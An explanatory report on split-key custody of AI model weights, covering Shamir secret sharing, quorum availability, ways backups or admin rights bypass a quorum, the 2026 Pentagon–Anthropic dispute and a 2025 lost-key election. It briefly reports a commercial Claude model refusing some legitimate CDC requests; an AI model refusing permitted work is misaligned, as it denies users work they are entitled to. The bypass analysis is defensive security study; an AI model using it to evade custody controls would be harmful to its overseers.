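# Lockout, refusal and emergency recovery when several keyholders must agree to unlock AI model weights

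## How splitting a key protects model weights, and how it can block access

A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that nobody can debug a model line by line because an automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. For the same reason, a developer who loses the weights has to pay for the training again. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the monitoring that the developer applies to its public version.

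Split-key custody is one way to control who can use model weights. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key into shares among several keyholders, who may be people or institutions. In a t-of-n scheme, unlocking the weights takes any t of the n keyholders, so no person can use the model alone. However, a large enough group of keyholders can also block everyone else from using it, deliberately or by accident. Election officials and server administrators have used split keys for years. No AI developer has publicly put its weights under a quorum of outside keyholders, so most of the evidence about how such a scheme would fail comes from other fields.

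### The case for shared custody

The proposal is meant mainly to guard against insiders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if a few people had sole use of models that beat top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, they could seize power even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, who can refuse, but someone who commands millions of obedient copies of such a model would need far fewer human helpers.

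A chief executive could gain sole access to a model by asking for an unmonitored version in order to work faster, or a head of state by demanding one on grounds of national security. Forethought expects employees to find either request hard to resist, so it wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Its suggestions for models without guardrails include requiring permission from several parties, sending all use through logged interfaces, or not training such models at all.

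Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project of nine founding states to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the technology allows it, each state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the states (six of nine) to agree. The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half of the computing power, from taking the finished model for itself. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

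A leader strong enough to stage a coup could abolish the safeguard first. Forethought accepts this objection for many of its measures, but replies that they become harder to remove as they become better established. A split key has an advantage over a company rule because an executive can cancel a rule with a memo but can't obtain a missing share that way. The advantage disappears if the executive can dismiss the keyholders and take over their devices, or can get an unencrypted copy of the weights.

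### From weights to shares

A practical scheme uses at least two keys. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key and stores the wrapped data key with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this layering as common, with a key management service protecting the second key. To split custody, the developer then divides the second key into shares, gives them to the keyholders and destroys every whole copy.

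Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and other secrets, already works much like this, with an extra layer. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, a data key protects the stored secrets, a root key protects the data key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares. Operators enter their shares one at a time, from different computers if they like, until there are enough to rebuild the key.

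The layers save work because the developer can replace a keyholder or change the threshold by re-wrapping one short key, without changing the much larger weight files. Splitting the weights directly would also be clumsy, since in the usual method each share would be about as large as the weights themselves.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes this method, which uses a polynomial instead of padlocks. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, because every possible group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

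The simplest useful case is 2-of-3, where the polynomial is a straight line. Two points fix a line and one point does not. Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the value at x = 0. The keyholders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

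f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 = 2, f(3) = 16 = 5 (mod 11).

So the shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Suppose the first two keyholders meet. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value changes by −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third keyholders can also recover the secret. Their values differ by −5 over two steps, and −5 is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 6 / 2 = 3.

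A single keyholder learns nothing about the secret from their share. Exactly one line passes through the point (1, 10) for each possible secret from 0 to 10. The slope is 10 if the secret is 0, 9 if it is 1, and 3 if it is 7. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the keyholder has. For a larger threshold t, the scheme uses a polynomial of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine. A real key also requires a prime larger than the key.

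The original method does not check whether the shares are correct. If the first keyholder hands in 9 instead of 10, the same calculation with the second share gives the wrong key, 5, and the two shares alone do not reveal which one is false. Newer versions include published values that expose a false share. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, reviews several versions used in election systems, where trustees hold shares of the key that decrypts the votes.

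The riskiest moment is the unlocking. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. If the machine secretly kept the key, shared custody would end the first time it was used. The danger is greater with weights because a model has to run on decrypted ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet usable at this scale. The shares should therefore be combined inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them, or inside similarly protected memory.

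Apart from the quorum, the machinery for releasing a key already exists. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps. The model's owner encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. A machine starts in a protected mode and sends evidence of exactly which processors and software it is running. A key service compares the evidence with approved values and, if they match, sends the key. The machine then reads the weights inside protected memory. NVIDIA offers the design to developers who want to install proprietary models in customers' own data centres. In this design, the model's owner alone controls the release.

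A developer cannot create a quorum just by listing several approvers in the key service's settings. If one administrator can rewrite that list, it does not enforce a 3-of-5 scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account could gain the right to decrypt simply by editing the access policy. A thief also does not need the keyholders if an unencrypted copy of the weights survives from training or in a careless backup.

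### How many can unlock, and how many can block

In a t-of-n scheme, any t keyholders acting together can misuse the weights. Any n − t + 1 keyholders can block access, because only t − 1 remain without them, and such a group is called a blocking set. Raising t by one means that misusing the weights takes one more keyholder and blocking access takes one fewer.

Shamir wrote that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group". For robust key storage he recommended n = 2t − 1, which makes the number of keyholders needed to block access equal to the number needed to unlock the weights. The table also shows the chance of finding a quorum at a given moment if each keyholder is independently unavailable 5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

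| Scheme | Keyholders needed to unlock | Keyholders needed to block | Chance that a quorum is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 85.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 99.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.88% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 99.94% |

For 3-of-3, the probability that all three keyholders are available is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857. A 2-of-3 scheme also works when exactly one keyholder is missing, which adds 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.135 and brings the total to 0.993.

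The 3-of-3 scheme allows access less often than a single keyholder, who would be available 95% of the time. Benaloh and colleagues make the same point about elections, where losing one trustee's key prevents the count if every key is necessary. Organisers respond by making backup copies, but each copy could also be stolen. The 5-of-7 scheme is a more reasonable trade-off. A misuser has to recruit five keyholders instead of the three needed under 3-of-5, and although access fails a little over three times as often, it still fails rarely.

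These figures describe a single moment, so they overstate the long-term reliability of a scheme that nobody maintains. A keyholder on a flight is only temporarily unavailable, but a share on a dead device is lost permanently. If each share had a 5% chance of permanent loss every year and nobody replaced any, a 3-of-5 scheme would have only a 68% chance of still working after ten years. Replacing shares is easy while enough survive, since Shamir's method allows new shares of the same secret to be made at any time. Reissuing all the shares also thwarts a thief who collects them slowly, because old and new shares can't be combined. For the same reason, a keyholder who misses the exchange is left with a useless share.

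### When keyholders fail together

The availability figures assume that keyholders become unavailable independently of one another, but real keyholders often have a lot in common. Suppose three of the five keyholders in a 3-of-5 scheme work for one employer, and a strike, bankruptcy or court order at that employer makes all three unavailable 5% of the time. Each keyholder is still unavailable 5% of the time, but when those three are unavailable together, the other two cannot form a quorum. Availability drops from 99.88% to 95%, the same as with a single keyholder. The employer can also unlock the weights by itself. Two-person approval inside an AI developer has this weakness, since both approvers answer to the same management.

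Keyholders in the same country share a risk, just as those with the same employer do, because one law can bind them all. Keyholders who use the same device model also share a risk, because one faulty update can disable every unit. A shared cause can block access if it affects at least n − t + 1 keyholders, and can expose the weights if it affects at least t. Even a rare shared cause can raise failure rates well above those in the table. For example, a 1% chance of an event that stops every keyholder raises the 3-of-5 scheme's failure rate from about 0.12% to 1.1%. Adding more keyholders exposed to the same event hardly helps.

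Elections suggest that this is normal. Benaloh and colleagues report that trustees typically all run identical software, usually from a single supplier. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees under a threshold scheme. The election administrator supplied their devices and afterwards kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Although the scheme required several trustees, a great deal depended in practice on one official's safes. Swiss Post has done better technically by generating its four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so that one software flaw should not expose them all. However, the expert teams running those machines all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority.

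Spreading shares among states does not stop a group of them from blocking access. Forethought's nine founding states are the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Under a 6-of-9 rule, it takes at least four states to block access, so either group could do it, although neither could unlock the weights alone. A trade dispute with the United States could easily lead all four chip countries to take the same side.

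### What a refusal stops

If a blocking set refuses, copies of the model that are already running keep running. The check before key release is "typically a one-time startup event", according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and a machine with the weights in memory needs no new permission to answer the next request. Vault, once open, similarly stays open until someone reseals it, the server restarts or its storage fails beyond recovery.

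The refusal stops anything that has to decrypt the stored weights again. A restarted machine has the encrypted files but no key, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that decryption then fail and the service stay down. The developer cannot load the model onto new machines to serve more users. In Vault's default setup, every additional server needs its own quorum. A backup does not help, because it contains the same encrypted weights under the same wrapped key. Technical staff also cannot train further from the stored weights, even to make the small adjustments that are routine in research. A training run already in progress could continue until a fault forced it to reload.

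A dispute among keyholders can also block maintenance. Under NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a new driver or a new version of the software that runs the model changes the evidence a machine presents, and the machine gets no production key until someone approves the change. If that approval needs the quorum, an operator who discovers a security hole during a dispute must either leave it open or take the model down with no assurance of being able to restart it. Emergency powers for operators do not solve this, because NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows them to relaunch a failed machine but gives them no unencrypted keys.

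So a refusal works slowly, and it is weakest against misuse already under way. An insider with a running copy of the model can keep using it until the next restart. A refusal also affects an honest operator, who loses machines one by one as they restart.

A designer can make refusals take effect sooner by making running copies depend on the key device at all times. HashiCorp notes that some Vault installations already need the device to be reachable throughout operation. An accidental outage can then do as much damage as a refusal. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, by contrast, keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to decrypt weights. That gives attackers fewer chances, but keyholders can't stop copies that are already running by refusing.

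A separate off switch avoids part of this dilemma. One Vault operator with full privileges can reseal a server, which erases the root key from its memory, and only a quorum can unseal it. Forethought's international project would likewise give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches in the data centres. If a state could use a switch alone, one state could halt the model and any four could keep it halted indefinitely.

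### Loss, holdout, deadlock and capture

When no quorum forms, the operator sees only that there are too few shares. This can happen for very different reasons, which can require different remedies.

The most innocent cause of blocked access is loss, where keyholders are willing to cooperate but cannot because a device has failed or someone has died without leaving the passphrase. Spare shares and regular replacement handle most losses. Once too few working shares remain, the result is lockout, and the remaining keyholders cannot recover the key even if they all agree.

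A holdout has a working share and no real objection to the request, but refuses in order to gain something, perhaps money or a concession on another matter. This works only if the others cannot unlock the weights without the holdout. In a 3-of-5 scheme with all five keyholders available, the others can proceed without any one of them. But if two shares are lost and nobody replaces them, the remaining three keyholders must all agree, which gives each a veto the designers never intended.

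Keyholders acting in good faith can still deadlock, because they may disagree about whether a model is safe to restart or who is entitled to request it. Deadlock is more likely when the voting rules don't match the decryption rules. In Forethought's project, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could carry most decisions by simple majority, but decryption would still require six states. The project could therefore properly vote for something that its keyholders then decline to unlock.

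Capture means someone else controls a keyholder, through theft, threats, payment or a legal order. The captor may want the weights, or may only want to deny them to others. Under a 5-of-7 scheme, five captured keyholders can unlock the weights and three can block access. Whenever the threshold t is more than a bare majority, blocking access takes fewer captured keyholders than unlocking the weights.

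Newer schemes publish check values that let a keyholder prove possession of a valid share without revealing it, which can distinguish a refusal from a lost share. The check values can't show why a keyholder refuses. A keyholder who wants a bribe and one who has correctly understood that the chief executive is planning a coup both contribute nothing, and in both cases the shares that do arrive fit every possible key equally well. Consent is just as hard to interpret. Benaloh and colleagues describe election trustees pressing the buttons they are told to press, and doubt that anyone would notice if an authority asked the trustees for extra decryptions.

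The key is split so that keyholders can successfully refuse access in the coup case. If a recovery path opened whenever a quorum failed to form, it would open in that case too, and the conspirators would only need a plausible story about an obstructive keyholder. Someone has to distinguish obstruction from a proper refusal using evidence that the key shares don't contain, such as who asked for access and what they meant to do with it. That person or body then has a power over the weights that splitting the key was supposed to deny to everyone.

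## What AI developers do now, and the 2026 dispute over a supplier's veto

AI developers already require two people to approve some uses of model weights. The published rules stop one employee from acting alone, but the company's management is still in charge of both approvers, so the rules do little to stop the senior insiders whom a split key should restrain.

### Two-person approval inside a company

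When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights now required authorization from two parties. This is one of more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers without state backing. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a slow enough connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. The company said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

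The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI developers, has drafted a stricter rule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026, sets out what a developer would need by 2028 or 2029 to withstand the world's most capable state hackers. Under control AC-3(2), developers would list the actions that need two approvers, especially operations involving their most capable models or the keys that protect those models.

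For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting. Interviewers question these custodians and their referees about the custodians' character, and the company monitors the custodians' work intensively. Custodians repeat the screening every 13 months. The developer may enforce the rule with split-knowledge cryptography, a form of split key, or with an approval workflow, in which software waits for two people to agree.

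*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI chips and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Confidential computing, which includes the protected memory and key-release checks in NVIDIA's design, controls which machines and software can read the weights, but not how many people must agree to unlock them.

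### Who controls the approvers

Under the SL5 draft, the company itself decides which jobs carry custodian status and whom to vet for them. It can also suspend the access of an employee whose behaviour raises an alarm. That is a sensible precaution against spies, but an executive could use the same power to remove an approver who kept refusing requests.

This power also makes a shortage of approvers easy to fix. If two custodians resign, the company vets two more. A developer can't have the same power over an outside quorum, because it could keep replacing keyholders who refused until enough agreed. An outside quorum therefore needs a procedure designed specifically to handle a shortage of keyholders.

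Requiring one of the two approvers to be a custodian makes access easier to block. Suppose a company has 13 authorized approvers. If any two can grant access, it is blocked only when at least 12 are absent or refuse. If one of the two must be a custodian, and only three of the 13 are custodians, those three can block access by themselves. If the company has only one custodian, that person has a veto.

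How approval is enforced matters as much as who approves. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can bypass an approval workflow, but not a split key. The SL5 draft accepts either method, although they offer very different protection against a senior insider.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the approvers | Who can replace one who refuses | What a chief executive needs to get around it |
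|---|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow inside a company | Management | Management | A compliant administrator, or two compliant approvers |
| Split key inside a company | Management | Management, if enough shares survive to issue a new one | Enough shares from people who work for the company |
| Quorum of independent outsiders | The parties to a custody agreement | Only whoever the agreement names | Consent from a quorum, or a copy outside the scheme |

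People who face a stream of requests get tired and start to approve everything, so developers may be tempted to have AI agents approve requests instead. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. One agent checking another therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a second person would. Keyholders who share an employer have a similar weakness, because a single cause can defeat both approvals.

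### When approval does not come

The basic wording of AC-3(2) comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and the SL5 draft reproduces NIST's commentary on it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety".

The urgent action with an AI model will often be to stop it, and a separate off switch can let one person do that. An urgent need to start a model is harder to handle. For example, a company whose security team relies on its own model might have to restart it during a cyberattack when one of the two approvers can't be reached.

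Thiergart and colleagues do not develop NIST's warning. Their draft includes availability among its security objectives but has no procedure for emergency access or for recovering a lost key. It covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others to existing government standards, so a later version may add these procedures.

Some of the measures the draft does cover could make a loss more likely. It allows AI chips to respond to tampering by erasing sensitive data, so a false alarm would also erase the data. The encryption devices between sites cut the connection when they fail, and the draft leaves open how to provide spares.

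The same gap appears in plans for secure weight modules, which Gekker and colleagues rank among the top ten priorities in AI security. A secure weight module would be a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model. In one proposed design, the weights sit in write-once memory, and the device has no command for reading them out. Users send requests and receive answers.

This would remove the danger that someone copies the weights from a machine after a quorum unlocks them, but a patient attacker could still train an imitation on the module's answers. The complete device is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by well-funded states will by itself take them 18 months to four years.

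Someone would still have to authorize a module and load the weights. Gekker and colleagues leave open who should generate, hold and replace the keys, and say the industry must settle this early because it has significant policy implications. With today's protected chips, the hardware vendor does this by default. Their plan does not cover emergency access or key recovery, even though they want the module to erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. If every copy of a model were inside such modules, a faulty update that triggered the tamper response in all of them could destroy the model.

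### How a backup gets around the quorum

The natural precaution is to keep another copy elsewhere. RAND, a research organisation, lists regular backups of model weights, stored in secure locations, among its security controls for AI. The control does not specify who may restore them, which is the most important thing to decide under split-key custody.

A backup under the same split key protects against fires and broken disks but not lockout. Protecting against lockout requires a backup under a separate key, and whoever controls that key can run the model without asking the keyholders.

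Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder in a 3-of-5 scheme has an independent 5% chance of being captured. The chance that a captor controls at least three of them is about 0.12%. The company can still truthfully describe its main key as 3-of-5 after giving one administrator a separate backup key. But if that administrator is just as easy to capture, the chance that a captor can unlock the weights rises to about 5.1%, more than 40 times as high.

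Limits on outgoing data help protect the weights from theft because the weights are enormous, but they don't protect an encryption key, which can be as short as 32 bytes and fit on a slip of paper. Under the SL5 draft, copies too large for the restricted connection leave a secure site on encrypted physical media. Once such a disk is in a vault elsewhere, the secrecy of its contents depends almost entirely on who can get the key.

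A developer could put the backup key under a second quorum. An attacker would target whichever quorum was easier to capture, so the second would have to be at least as hard to capture as the first. It would also need mostly different keyholders, or the event that blocked the main key would probably block the backup too. Versions of the model saved during training need the same protection. Outside keyholders also cannot easily check that the developer has kept no other copy.

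### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If a developer closed all these gaps, its keyholders could stop a model from starting. Any government that relied on the model would depend on people it could not overrule. In 2026 the US government reacted severely to a supplier that had much less power than these keyholders would have.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company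 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

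On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because together they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and essential to the military.

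Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on non-military work. After a formal determination on 3 March, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

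The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The government first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, but it dropped most of that argument during the case. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

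The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim based largely on the company's public criticism. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it due process. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's position, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when it depends on an AI system whose vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

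The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

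At the hearing in May, two of the three judges talked about the model itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude might not work the way the government wanted. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Katsas's opinion treated balancing the risks of new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

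Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

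### What keyholders could expect from a government

Whatever the full court decides, a government can decline to buy a model that comes with a veto. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. A developer that uses outside custody could therefore lose its military contracts without any formal designation. A government that accepts restrictions at first may also object to them later. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's government models with restrictions in March 2025 and demanded the removal of those restrictions that autumn.

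A government that considered the model essential might try to compel cooperation, as Hegseth threatened to do. The two court rulings concern the designation, so they do not settle whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to drop such restrictions, let alone force a keyholder to hand over a share. If a court ordered a quorum of keyholders in one country to hand over their shares and enforced the order, the government could unlock the weights. Spreading keyholders across several countries makes this harder, but a defence ministry would probably object more to a foreign keyholder than to an American company.

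Anthropic is only partly comparable to a keyholder, because it trains and updates Claude. A suspicious customer can therefore imagine it introducing a hidden defect. Someone who only holds a key share should not arouse that suspicion, because they cannot change how the model behaves.

Hegseth's complaint about a veto would apply more strongly to keyholders. Anthropic could object to a use of Claude but could not switch it off inside the Pentagon's systems, whereas a blocking set of keyholders could prevent a model from restarting. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, while a refusal by keyholders could take effect as soon as a hardware fault forced a restart. But keyholders would have less say than Anthropic wanted over what the model does, because they control only whether the weights are unlocked.

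Keyholders could also be blamed for accidents. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked promptly with its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A keyholder whose device failed during a crisis might face a similar accusation, and would find it hard to rebut without a way to prove that the failure was genuine. A custody agreement could reduce suspicion by specifying the grounds on which keyholders may refuse and how quickly they must respond.

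## A lost key share: the IACR election of 2025

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is a professional body for academic cryptographers. It runs the field's best-known conferences, and its members elect most of its board. In 2025 it had to throw out a completed online election because one of three keyholders had lost a key.

### How the association lost its result

Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Members voted for a president, a vice president, a treasurer, a secretary and three directors using Helios, an open-source system that runs in a web browser. *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever with a voting-systems specialist, explains that Helios can add up votes while they are still encrypted. The trustees who hold the key then decrypt only the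 total.

Decrypting the total required a contribution from each of the three trustees. Two uploaded theirs. The third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his private key and could not recover it. On 21 November IACR (2025) told members that it was technically impossible to obtain the result. The IACR called the loss an honest human mistake but did not say when or how it happened.

The association voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same electoral roll and candidates. Voting was to run until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla took his place. The association also promised to adopt a 2-of-3 rule and to give trustees a clear written procedure.

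IACR's list of directors shows all seven posts filled for 2026 to 2028, so the second election evidently produced a result. The list doesn't show whether the trustees decrypted that result under the new rule. They had little time to prepare for the rule, because Helios encrypts votes with a key that the trustees must create before voting opens, and the new vote opened on the day of the announcement.

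### Why the count needed all three keys

The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from learning the result or reading individual votes on their own. Helios publishes the encrypted ballots, so anyone with the complete key could read them.

The IACR had worried about insiders from the start. Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010) reported on a trial of the Helios voting system in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*. They thought the stakes were too low for outsiders to put much effort into an attack, but noted that the association's officers had almost unlimited control of its server and were likely to stand for election. They therefore ran the trial on a server outside the association's control. They also planned for every member of the election committee to hold a key.

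The 2025 announcement said the three committee members acted as trustees "in accordance with the bylaws", but IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025) do not require a 3-of-3 rule. They call for a committee of at least three board members and for at least two independent people to verify the tally, and don't mention splitting a key. The software better explains why all three shares were needed. According to Security Cryptography Whatever, the version of Helios that the association used could not decrypt with fewer than all the key shares, although other programmers have published modified versions that can.

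Benaloh and colleagues describe how Helios makes its key. Each trustee picks a secret number and publishes a public key calculated from it. The software multiplies the public keys together, and voters' browsers encrypt votes with the product. In a toy version, the public keys are powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. If the trustees pick 4, 9 and 5, they publish

2⁴ = 16, 2⁹ = 6, 2⁵ = 9 (mod 23).

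The election key is 16 × 6 × 9 = 13 (mod 23). Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this is also 2¹⁸. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 2¹⁸ is the same as 2⁷. Decrypting a vote takes either the exponent 7 or a contribution from every trustee. The combined contributions have the same effect as the exponent, so nobody needs to work it out.

If the third trustee loses the number 5, the other two can recover it in the toy version by trying all eleven exponents until one gives the published value 9. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method on ordinary computers can find the exponent in a reasonable time. So nobody could calculate the missing key, even though the association had published enough information to determine it.

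This method is attractive because it is simple. The trustees don't have to exchange any secrets, and Benaloh and colleagues note that a knowledgeable trustee could review the dozen or so lines of code during the key ceremony, the meeting at which trustees generate their keys. However, like any rule that needs every key, it fails if even one is unavailable. The bylaws allow a committee of more than three, but each extra trustee would have made a failure more likely.

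### Whether two trustees could collude under the new rule

Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) soon objected that if the association split the key to stop two trustees from colluding, its remedy, a 2-of-3 rule, defeats that purpose. They are right, although heise online's *WTF* describes the change as only a slight weakening.

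Two dishonest trustees could read how individual members voted, or find out who was winning before voting closed. Unlike a lost key, which is discovered at the count, this could happen privately on their own computers, so the lack of any known case is weak evidence that it never happens. They could not simply announce a false result, because anyone can check a Helios tally against the published ballots.

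The table compares four rules, assuming for illustration that each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key and a 1% chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough trustees would collude to read votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3-of-4 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
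| 3-of-5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lost result about 100 times less likely and successful collusion about 300 times more likely. On these assumptions the change is still worthwhile, because the original rule would lose the result of roughly one election in 34. But a 3-of-4 rule would have given the association most of the benefit without giving up its original aim, since one trustee can lose a key without stopping the count and no two trustees can read anything. One commenter on Schneier's site recommended 3-of-5, which protects even better against lost keys. Both rules need more trustees, and the bylaws already allow a larger committee.

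Collusion is probably likelier than the table suggests, because the trustees all sit on the same board.

It is also unclear who may lower the threshold. The bylaws require members to approve a "substantial change to the voting system" in advance, but don't specify whether a new threshold counts as substantial. The election committee announced the 2-of-3 rule with the board's approval. This hardly matters in a small association, but for model weights, going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 would let any two keyholders unlock a model that previously required all three. The pressure to make that change would be greatest just after a failure, so a custody agreement should specify in advance who can make it.

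The bylaws contain one fallback that does not involve the keys. The association may return to the paper ballots it used until 2008 at any time, without asking its members. This works because voters can fill in another ballot.

### Backups, thresholds and key ceremonies

Ben Adida, who created Helios, told *The New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part of such a system, even for the world's best cryptographers (quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security). Election organisers had found ways to cope with a lost key long before 2025, some of which work with unmodified Helios.

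The simplest safeguard is to keep copies of each trustee's key. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a backup of one trustee's key is less dangerous than a backup of a single master key, because a thief would need a copy of every trustee's key. The Belgian university UCLouvain kept backups when it used Helios for its own election. It chose trustees from several groups of voters and brought in outside experts to help them. At an in-person ceremony, the trustees generated their keys on laptops with no hard disks or network connections, then saved them, with backups, on several USB sticks. Afterwards they checked that the public keys on the election site matched their own.

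Trustees can also hold copies of one another's keys. If three trustees sit in a circle and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, each then holds two of the three keys. Any two trustees together have the full set, so the arrangement works as a 2-of-3 scheme without new software. It would have saved the association's first count, but like the new rule, it allows any two trustees to collude.

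Another arrangement puts trustees in pairs, with both members of a pair holding the same key. With three pairs, the count can go ahead if one trustee loses a key, and two dishonest trustees can't read the votes. But this takes six people, and the count fails if both members of a pair lose their copies.

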